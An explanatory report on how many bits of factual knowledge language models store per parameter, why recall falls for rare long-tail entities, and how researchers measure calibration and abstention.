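# How much language models can store about rare entities, and whether they know what they are missing

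## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a stretch of text continues. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, from which it picks up facts such as capitals, birthdays and who directed which film. It stores the facts it retains in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, rather than in a database. Developers fix the number of parameters before training starts. Models do well on questions about famous people and places and much worse on questions about obscure ones. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a model can store about rare entities (an entity is any particular person, place, organisation, event or work) and whether it can tell which facts it lacks.

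The Teton Dam, an earthen dam in Idaho, collapsed at 11:57 a.m. on 5 June 1976, according to the Idaho Office of Emergency Management's *1976 Teton Dam Collapse*. If someone asks a model that cannot search the web when the dam collapsed, it might reply "5 June 1976", or just as fluently "17 March 1978", or it might say "I don't know". The wrong date does the most damage, because a reader who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell it from the right one.

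*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies in the same way. Its benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, has 4,326 short questions and grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, however much it hedges. A reply that tells the user to look up the answer online counts as not attempted.

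An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer instead of guessing. In this report, a hallucination is a wrong factual answer that the model states as fact, though many writers use the word for any unsupported output. The two can be hard to tell apart. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA benchmark, describes a question about how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department. The reference answer is seven. One reply said that the show never gives an exact number, which sounds like an abstention but is a claim about the show, and a false one according to the reference answer.

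### How training puts facts into parameters

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a training document, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For each parameter, the program works out which direction of change would reduce the penalty and shifts the parameter slightly that way. It repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

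Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The Teton Dam failed in June 1976." A model early in training may have learned that a month tends to follow "failed in" but not which month, so it gives "June" a probability of about one in twelve. The update raises that probability a little. Only the dam's name points to June, so the prediction can improve next time only if the parameters link the two. If enough such updates accumulate, the words "Teton Dam" make "June" likely, and the model stores the fact only in this sense. It has no entry for the dam that anyone could look up, and the parameters involved are also used for grammar and many other facts.

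An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, in any wording. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, use the term to distinguish exposures from passes over the data, because one pass can contain the same fact many times. They suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might include the capital of the United States a thousand times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, a million times. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes a model as learning a fact through small gains, one at each exposure, with some forgetting after each. A fact with few exposures therefore has few gains to offset the forgetting.

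Researchers test what a model has retained with closed-book questions, which it must answer from its parameters alone, without documents or a search tool. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student who has to memorise everything before the exam. If the model has a search tool, a right answer shows that it can find and read a page, but reveals little about what it stores. The paper also points out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact. The objective rewards good prediction over the text as a whole, so predicting one obscure date correctly makes little difference.

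### Facts as tuples, and their size in bits

Counting facts requires a unit. Allen-Zhu and Li treat a piece of knowledge as a tuple of a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Teton Dam, collapse date, 5 June 1976) or (It Happened One Night, director, Frank Capra). Many trivia questions give the name and the attribute, and the model has to supply the value. Much of what people would call knowledge, such as why the dam failed, does not fit this form. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser unit, a proposition that links two entities, because the relations in real documents are often too involved for a single attribute. The tuple's advantage is that it lets one assign a size to a fact.

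The size comes in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and in general a choice among D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits. A birth month is one of twelve, so it takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A university out of a list of 300 takes about 8.2. These numbers of options come from the artificial biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li generate for their experiments, in which a program picks the details of each invented person at random:

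| Attribute | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 12 months × 28 days × 200 years = 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |

The facts about one person take about 47 bits to store, leaving aside the name and the pronoun. The last row, where the person works, adds no bits because each employer has one headquarters, and the model has already stored the employer and where it is based. Real facts often depend on each other in this way. Most people attend a university in their own country, so a real person's university usually takes fewer bits to store than the number of universities in the world would suggest.

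Measuring in bits also counts partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed a birth month from twelve equally likely options to three has gained two of the 3.6 bits. The training penalty, with the logarithm taken to base 2, measures the bits the model is still missing. It is 3.6 bits when the model gives the right month a probability of one in twelve, and it falls towards zero as the model learns the fact. A right answer is stronger evidence of storage when the fact contains more bits, because a random guess is less likely to be right. Such a guess gets the month right one time in twelve, but the university only one time in 300.

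A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has stored divided by its number of parameters. Researchers can measure this ratio with artificial biographies like these.

### The long tail

The number of exposures varies enormously from one entity to another, in a pattern known as Zipf's law. When items are ranked by how often they occur, their frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. The second word is about half as common as the first, and the third is somewhat more than a third as common.

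Entities follow a similar pattern. Suppose a training text mentions a million different entities and follows Zipf's law exactly. If the most mentioned entity appears a million times, the tenth appears 100,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times, and the last once. The top thousand entities, a tenth of one per cent, then receive about 52 per cent of all mentions, while the 900,000 least mentioned share about 16 per cent. These rarely mentioned entities are called the long tail.

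Real corpora roughly follow the formula. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a training corpus from English Wikipedia and counted the hyperlinks to each entity. Wikipedia's editors normally link only the first mention in an article, so the count is closer to the number of articles that mention an entity than to the number of mentions. About 993,000 entities receive exactly one link, 2.2 million receive two to ten, 967,000 receive up to a hundred, 141,000 receive up to a thousand, and 13,000 receive more than that. So about three quarters of the linked entities have ten links or fewer. Any one *fact* about such an entity can appear even less often, because a passing mention of a village seldom includes its founding date.

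Even in a short list of well-known things, some are mentioned much less often than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of one open model, OLMo-2-13B, and finds that a few, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than most of the others.

The boundary of the tail is a matter of convention. *TailNLG* (2026) uses Wikidata, a database of structured statements about entities, and sets the boundary where the top 20 per cent of entities account for 80 per cent of the statements. This puts the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail, but not London or Google. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, notes that the literature has no single agreed definition. It extends the term to specialised expertise,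 languages with little text online, and history that few people write about on the modern web. All of these are rare in training text, and for entities, rarity is also the easiest part to count.

### Encoding, recall and self-knowledge

When we say that someone knows when the Teton Dam failed, we usually mean that they have the date in memory, can give it when asked, and are aware that they can. A language model can meet some of these conditions without the others, and a lot of the confusion in the subject comes from using "know" for all three.

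A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it when given text like that in which it learned it, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article on a dam, cut off just before a date. It can recall the fact if it can also produce it in answer to a plain question. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The first answer is hard to explain unless the model's parameters store the link between band and club, yet the second question does not elicit it. A score of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish this failure from one in which the model never stored the fact, so researchers have devised separate tests for encoding and recall.

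A model may also have self-knowledge, meaning it can tell before it answers whether it will be right. A model that gives the correct date for the dam, but beforehand puts its chance of success at 20 per cent, has recall without self-knowledge. The reverse is also possible. One question in Haas and colleagues' benchmark is where David Hibbett took his bachelor's degree (the University of Massachusetts Amherst), and a model that has stored nothing about Hibbett can still reply, accurately, that it does not know. In principle, such self-knowledge takes little storage, because whether a model can answer a given question is a yes-or-no matter and so takes at most one bit, compared with 8.2 bits for a university out of 300. The knowledge boundary is the division between the questions that a model answers reliably from memory and all others. A model with good self-knowledge would abstain on questions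 beyond it.

Researchers often use two measures of self-knowledge, both of which need a confidence score for each answer. The score may be a percentage that the model generates as text, or the share of times it produces the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 75 per cent confidence, three quarters are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidences of 90, 80 and 40 per cent, and two wrong ones at 60 and 30. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong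 answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse, which is why papers such as *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) report them separately. A model that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and always states 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second model answers half the questions correctly, stating 99 per cent confidence when it is right and 95 per cent when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1. A developer could make the second model trustworthy by having it abstain whenever its confidence falls below 97 per cent, but no threshold would help with the first.

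## How many bits of fact a parameter holds

A capacity ratio is the number of bits of fact a model has stored divided by its parameter count. The parameter count is easy to find, but the number of bits can't be measured for a model trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows how many facts the text contains, how often each one appears, or which ones the model could have guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves.

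### Invented people

Their program invents between 10,000 and 20 million people, draws each person's details from the lists of dates, cities, universities, majors and employers described above, and writes a six-sentence biography. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, has a degree in communications and works at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Each attribute has 50 sentence templates. Every time the program writes about Forger, it picks templates again and shuffles their order, so the same facts almost always appear in new wording.

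The models start from random parameters and are trained only on biographies, so anything a model outputs about Forger must come from that text. Because the program drew every detail at random, the model cannot infer her university from her birthplace and has to store both. Most of the models follow the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The main experiments use models with one million to half a billion parameters.

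The next step turns the training penalty into stored bits. The average penalty over the whole text would mislead, because most words in a biography belong to the templates. A model that correctly predicts "and guidance from faculty members" has learned nothing about anyone. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the penalty only over the tokens that make up names and values. With N people and the penalties expressed in bits, their formula for the biographies comes to:

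bits stored = N × (log₂ N₀ − name penalty) + N × (log₂ S₀ − value penalty)

Here N₀ is the number of names the program could have chosen, 160 million, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of a person's details. Log₂ S₀ is 47.6, the total of about 47 bits from the earlier table plus one bit for the pronoun.

The value part of the formula gives partial credit. A model that has stored every fact about a person has no value penalty and is credited with all 47.6 bits. If it has stored everything except the university, and assigns equal probability to the 300 candidates, it loses 8.2 bits and is credited with 39.4.

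Names need different treatment because a name is not the answer to a question. At the start of a new biography, a model that has perfectly memorised a list of N people gives each name a probability of 1/N, so its name penalty is log₂ N. Narrowing the N₀ = 160 million possible names to the N real ones counts as log₂ (N₀/N) bits per name, or four bits if the list has ten million people.

Allen-Zhu and Li use a counting argument to prove that a model needs room for at least this many bits, apart from some small terms. Suppose the program could have produced 2^B different sets of biographies, and a model could learn any of them perfectly. Each set must leave the model with different parameters, since identical parameters would give identical answers. So the parameters need at least 2^B possible settings, which means they hold at least B bits. This is also why the biographies have to be random.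 For one fixed set of facts, an engineer could write the answers into the surrounding software, and a model with no adjustable parameters would score perfectly.

### Two bits per parameter, or one

After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models at every size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. The limit was fairly sharp, since models learned nearly all of a set of biographies when it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Deep, narrow models did about as well as shallow, wide ones. In a second family of artificial data, Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes from 1 to 50 and the number of options per value from 10 to 10,000, and the peak stayed at or slightly above 2 bits per parameter.

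After only 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture also began to matter. The LLaMA and Mistral designs, which many open models have used, stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li trace the gap to "gated" feed-forward layers, which are harder to train. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Removing them cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 at 100 exposures, but made almost no difference at 1,000. The attention layers, which move information between positions, can evidently store facts too, although researchers often describe the feed-forward layers as the place where a transformer keeps them.

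At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits. A person's details take 47.6 bits and the name about 5.4, or 53 in all, so the model has room for roughly 3.8 million people. At 1 bit per parameter, it has room for about 1.9 million. The number falls by slightly more than half because each name takes slightly more bits to pick out when the list is shorter.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of two common ways of making models cheaper to run:

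| Training and storage | Bits per parameter | People held by 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, parameters at 16 or 8 bits | 2 | 3.8 million |
| 1,000 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 | 2.9 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 1.9 million |
| 1,000 exposures, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 1.3 million |
| 100 exposures, mixture of 32 experts | about 0.7 | 1.2 million |

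Quantization means rounding each parameter to a coarser number, usually after training, so that the model takes up less memory. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Rounding these to 8 bits removed almost none of the knowledge, so a quarter of the bits in the smaller file stored facts about invented people. Rounding to 4 bits halved the file again but removed about two thirds of the knowledge. On these figures, a fixed amount of memory would hold more facts with an 8-bit model than with a 4-bit model that has twice as many parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding tool, though, and suggest that a good 4-bit model may need the rounding built into training.

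A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. In the version with 32 experts, each token used 8.8 per cent of the parameters. Capacity dropped by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100, whereas it would have dropped about elevenfold if storage depended on the parameters in use. The total parameter count of such a model is therefore a much better guide to how many facts it can store than the active count.

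All these figures measure how much the models store. To test recall, Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?") and then asked about the other half. The models could recall most of the stored facts. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in models filled to the limit, by a factor of about 1.2. Recall depended on the varied wording of the biographies. A model trained on one fixed paragraph per person stored nearly as many bits but could answer almost no questions.

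From these results, Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The storage figure extends a steady trend to a model 14 times larger than any in the main experiments. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is closer to a guess than a measurement. They put the two sources at 20.5 billion words at most and believe that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which allows less than 0.7 bits per word. Forger's biography has about one bit per word, but real prose repeats itself far more than a list of random details, so the guess may well be right.

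Allen-Zhu and Li leave unused rows of GPT-2's embedding table out of their parameter count. The table has one row of numbers for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the biographies use only 3,275 of those tokens. Without the unused rows, the smallest standard GPT-2 has 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. If those rows were counted, 2 bits per parameter for a model of that size would become about 1.4.

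### Random strings and the figure of 3.6

A higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, also circulates. It comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which studied how much training text a model retains, rather than how many facts, and separated this from what the model has learned about text in general.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" with a 31-digit number. The model may have memorised the line from its training data, or it may have learned to multiply. They count only the first as unintended memorization, which they define through compression. A good model of English can encode a typical sentence in fewer bits because it gives likely words short codes. If the model under test can encode a particular sentence in fewer bits than a reference model that captures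 the general patterns of the language, the difference is the amount it has memorised about that sentence.

To measure the most a model can store, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models, from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704. If a trained model can encode a string in 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits about it. The models stored small collections of strings completely. As the collections grew, the total number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to the model's size. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings.

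Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter. Switching to 32-bit numbers doubled the file size but raised the average only to 3.83. The extra precision evidently adds little to how much a model can store, which agrees with the finding that 8-bit rounding does no harm.

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter are compatible because they count different things. Every token of a random string is new information, and all of it counts. In a biography only the name and the details count, but the model must also use parameters to learn English sentence patterns, and which of the 50 phrasings introduce a birthplace and which an employer. Retrieving facts from biographies is probably harder too. The next token of a random string always follows the same tokens in the same order, whereas a model has to find Forger's university from her name, whatever the sentence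 around it looks like. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer per item, and their runs would have shown each of those 36,000 strings about 57,000 times.

The earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from the loss calculation, and quantization was a separate test. Morris and colleagues, who call their own number "slightly larger", mistakenly describe the earlier one as an estimate made by quantization. The lower figure is more useful for a question about rare entities because it counts facts that a model can recall from a name.

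### Real records and a trillion parameters

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured capacity on real facts, which are less tidy than invented ones. They used a commercial table of ten million companies with 22 fields, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude, and trained models to supply the value when given the company and the field. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95 per cent of them exactly. This test is stricter than counting bits, because a nearly correct longitude counts as wrong.

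Capacity again grew linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues fitted a line to models with up to 38 million parameters outside the embedding table, and it correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. Additional passes over the data increased capacity by less and less, until it levelled off at about 1,000 passes. To check this plateau, the researchers gave a model ten per cent more facts than its predicted maximum, and it failed to learn them even after 3,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model could hardly memorise any set of facts to the required accuracy.

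They repeated the experiment on Wikidata and extrapolated the linear trend to all of its roughly 15 billion statements. Storing these would take about 1,000 billion parameters, even if each statement appeared 100 times in training. That is about 67 parameters per fact, which looks inefficient compared with the biographies. If every Wikidata value were one of a hundred million equally likely entities, each would take about 27 bits, and all the statements together would take about 400 billion bits. Storing them would require 400 billion parameters at 1 bit per parameter, which is Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for 100 exposures, or 200 billion at 2 bits per parameter.

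Some of the difference must come from the 95 per cent rule, and some perhaps from imperfect training settings. The estimate also describes a model more than 3,000 times larger than any that Lu and colleagues trained. It is best read as an order of magnitude, and is probably too high. Models with a trillion parameters can now be built, but ordinary text still falls far short of providing 100 exposures to every statement in Wikidata.

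Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model saves space when one fact follows from another. In principle it should, just as the city of work added no bits to Forger's biography. The model did save space on closely matched fields, such as a company's type and its type code, but not when it had to learn the same fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back. Storing both directions took as much room as storing two unrelated facts. The model also saved no space on facts derived from two others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Counting bits assumes that nothing is stored twice, so it can underestimate how many parameters a model will use.

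### A logarithm that leaves out the table

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict all of this. It argues that earlier researchers found a linear relationship because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little, and that a better-trained model would need far fewer parameters.

Their facts are random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France), with one token for each entity and one for each relation. For a given number of facts, they look for the narrowest one-layer transformer that can learn them all. A transformer's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token, which is also the length of a row in its embedding table. They search automatically for good training settings and allow up to 40,000 exposures per fact.

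The necessary width rose only from about 3 to 19 as the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920. A logarithmic curve fits the measurements well, and a statistical test rejects a straight line and a power law. The number of parameters outside the embedding table depends on the square of the width, so it also grows very slowly. The model that stores 49,920 facts has 4,617 of these parameters, fewer than one for every ten facts.

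The embedding table is missing from that count. Each entity is a token with its own row, so the table grows with every entity that the experimenters add. Basareh and colleagues follow a common convention in reporting the two parts separately, and further on in the paper they add them together. The sums for four of their data sets are:

| Facts | Width | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits of fact | Bits per parameter, all counted |
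|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 252 | 132 | 442 | 1.15 |
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 6,257 | 1.80 |
| 12,480 | 16 | 3,312 | 66,608 | 150,000 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 700,000 | 2.18 |

In the last row, each of the 49,920 answers is one of 16,640 entities and so takes 14.02 bits, for a total of 700,000 bits. The model's table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, one row for each entity and one for each of the three relations. The whole model has 320,834 parameters, about one per cent of them outside the table. It therefore stores 2.18 bits per parameter, very close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found with a different kind of data.

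The 4,617 parameters could not have held all the facts alone, because each would have needed to store about 152 bits and a 32-bit number holds at most 32. More than three quarters of the information must therefore be in the table. Adding a single entity to the largest data set also shows this. The entity brings three new facts, worth about 42 bits, and adds a row of 19 numbers to the table, which is about 2.2 bits for each new parameter.

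Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explain how such a narrow network can work. They prove that a logarithmic width is enough if training can shape each subject's embedding. In their construction, a person's embedding consists of short codes placed end to end, one for the birthplace, one for the occupation and so on. The rest of the network only has to pick out the code that matches the question. To test this, they froze the feed-forward layers of a trained model and gave it an entirely new set of facts with fresh embeddings. The frozen layers worked on the new facts without retraining, so they could not have been storing the old ones. They note that their construction uses about as many parameters in total as constructions that keep the facts elsewhere.

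Basareh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the table could not grow with the facts. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the entities from 9,216 to 96 and raising the relations from 1 to 96. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. With 96 entities, the table has 8,640 parameters and the rest of the network has 24,975, so most of the storage has moved out of the table. Counting all parameters, the models store about 2.2 bits per parameter with 9,216 entities and about 1.8 with 96. Their deepest models, with 16 layers, store about 1.9.

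The logarithm therefore does not establish their claim that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest. Storage in these experiments still grows roughly in proportion to the total number of parameters. A developer of an ordinary model can't use the same trick for rare entities, because the vocabulary is fixed before training. The Teton Dam, for example, has no row of its own, only tokens it shares with many other names. The network has to build a representation of the dam from those tokens, using parameters in its other layers.

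Basareh and colleagues show that tuning matters. When they searched only for the best learning rate and batch size, roughly as earlier studies had done, the parameters outside the table grew faster than the number of facts. Under this limited search, they also couldn't see whether models needed fewer parameters for facts that follow from one another. With the full search, models needed less width for symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's) and two-step ones (a mother's parent is a grandparent) than for unrelated facts. This suggests that the waste Lu and colleagues reported came partly from training, though the two groups used very different data.

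Two bits per parameter is not a proven ceiling either. Basareh and colleagues repeated the width experiment with the design of OLMo-3, a recent open model, and it learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, where the GPT-2 design needed about 14. Those facts contain 68,780 bits, or roughly 5.3 bits per parameter if the model uses one embedding table for both input and output, and 2.7 if it uses two. Both values are higher than any in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but they come from a tiny model with an unusually large embedding table.

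### What the mathematics allows

*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise labels for N different inputs with a number of parameters that grows only as the square root of N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million inputs, this means something like a thousand parameters. The result concerns how small a transformer could be in principle, whether or not training would produce one that small.

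Each of those parameters, however, needs a precision that also grows as the square root of N, so in this example each would be about a thousand bits long. The model still takes about a million bits, and no model could use fewer, because a million yes-or-no labels can form 2^1,000,000 different patterns and each pattern needs its own setting of the parameters. Basareh and colleagues again leave out the embedding table when they compare their logarithm favourably with this square root. With the table included, their largest model has 320,834 parameters, whereas the square root of 49,920 is about 223.

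Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study conditions closer to those of a real network. They give each token a fixed random embedding that training cannot adjust, and ask how many facts the remaining parameters can hold. Their basic storage device is a d-by-d grid of numbers. Storing a fact means multiplying each number in the answer's embedding by each number in the subject's embedding, then adding the resulting grid to the existing one. Multiplying the grid by a subject's embedding then gives back the answer's embedding plus some noise from the other facts. Random embeddings overlap very little, so the noise stays small enough to identify the answer until the number of facts approaches d², the number of parameters in the grid.

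They prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts in this way nearly in proportion to its number of parameters, using either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer, and that a few bits of precision per parameter are enough. When they trained such models, the number of facts learned rose linearly with model size. They also note that training could not find the square-root constructions if the parameters had ordinary precision. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends this work to models trained on a limited number of examples and finds storage close to the parameter count in some conditions.

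Nichani and colleagues also prove a limit for models that are too small to store every fact. Such a model's penalty is at least what it would be if the model stored the most frequent facts perfectly and stored nothing about the rest. Suppose that each of the million entities from the earlier example, whose mentions follow Zipf's law, has one fact of equal size, which comes up as often as the entity does. Even with ideal training, a model with room for a tenth of these facts does best by storing the ones about the 100,000 most mentioned entities. The other 900,000 entities account for only 16 per cent of mentions, so the model avoids 84 per cent of the possible penalty despite storing nothing about them.

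### From invented people to a real model

A model trained only on biographies can use almost all its parameters to store them, but a general model must also fit grammar, many human languages, programming, arithmetic and habits of reasoning into the same parameters. None of these experiments measures how much room that leaves for facts. Estimating that requires testing released models, whose training text is far less controlled.

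When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text instead of random strings, memorization of individual passages rose only until the data filled the model. After that, the models retained less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Current models train on far more text than it takes to fill them. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each training token. Almost everything it learned must therefore be patterns that apply to many passages, rather than isolated facts such as an obscure date.

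Real facts are partly predictable, unlike the invented ones in the biographies. Someone with a Hungarian name was probably born in Hungary, and a model that has learned this needs fewer bits to store the birthplace. The saving is smaller for the details that make a question about an obscure person hard, such as an exact date, because little else in the text helps predict them.

The number of exposures is a more serious difference. Allen-Zhu and Li's two ratios apply when the model sees every fact 1,000 times or 100 times, and they found lower ratios when they mixed in low-value text. Counts of Wikipedia links suggest that facts about rare entities often get far fewer than 100 exposures. Neither ratio applies to a fact that appears five times in training, and the model may not learn such a fact even when it has plenty of room for it.

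## Why recall falls for rare entities

Badhe and colleagues explain that how much a fact changes the parameters during training is, on average, proportional to how often it appears. Rare facts therefore produce few, erratic updates, and later updates from common material can overwrite them.

Storing such a fact also hardly reduces the training penalty. If a 16-bit birth date appears five times in 15 trillion tokens, storing it perfectly lowers the average penalty by about five trillionths of a bit per token. Predicting commas slightly better would lower the penalty far more, and it draws on the same parameters.

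### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much this competition reduces capacity. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of people whose facts counted as useful, and each of these people appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths, the junk, described people from a pool of 100 million. Without junk, 100 exposures had given a capacity of about 1 bit per parameter. With junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. The loss shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.5 at 600. Even after 1,000 exposures, in a run 80 times as long as the 100-exposure run without junk, capacity was still 1.3 times lower than in that shorter run.

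The damage evidently comes from a constant stream of new facts that never recur, each of which pushes the parameters in its own direction. The junk facts did not fill the parameters. With 200,000 useful people, the run contained about 140 million junk biographies, so a typical junk person appeared once or twice, too seldom for the model to learn anything about them. (Allen-Zhu and Li give an average of 0.2 appearances, which seems to leave out the factor of seven.) When they drew the junk from only 1,000 people, it caused no loss of useful facts. Web pages contain many facts that never recur, such as product serial numbers.

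Allen-Zhu and Li undid most of the damage from junk data by putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography. The loss in storage capacity at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the model stored as much as it had after 100 exposures without junk. The token marks text whose facts recur, and the model learned to treat that text differently without being told which source was better. A developer could get a similar effect by adding each document's source domain, such as wikipedia.org, to its text. Every labelled fact in this experiment appeared at least 100 times, so the result doesn't show that a label would help a model store a fact it sees only five times.

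### A threshold for each fact

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 per cent or less of the training tokens. Above 30 per cent, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30 per cent of the tokens and 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent.

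Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20 per cent share, the researchers extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. The model was large enough to store the biographies themselves. If their details contain about as many bits as those in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, all 320,000 total less than 20 million bits, and the model could hold 140 million at 2 bits per parameter.

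Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to the knapsack problem, in which someone with limited space packs whatever gives the most value for the space it takes. Web text always has more patterns to learn, but each further bit of capacity spent on them lowers the penalty by less. Suppose that a model has a capacity of M bits, and that its best possible penalty on web text is C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text lowers the penalty by about αA / M^(α+1). One more bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency f lowers it by f. The model with the lowest penalty therefore stores the fact only if

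f > αA / M^(α+1)

The biographies all have the same frequency, so they cross this threshold almost together and accuracy jumps. Facts in real text have many different frequencies, so accuracy over the whole collection can rise smoothly even if each fact has its own threshold.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at varying frequencies, and recorded the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80 per cent. This threshold fell as models grew, with an exponent of 1.15. The formula predicts 1.28, based on how the penalty on web text falls with size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues also tested released models on questions from the PopQA benchmark, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. They found a roughly similar pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen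 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, though the slope differed between families.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models recovered with longer training, but these did not. The filler text may explain the difference. A model can learn almost nothing from junk people who appear only once or twice, so learning about them is never a better use of its parameters than storing facts about rare entities, whereas learning from web text always is.

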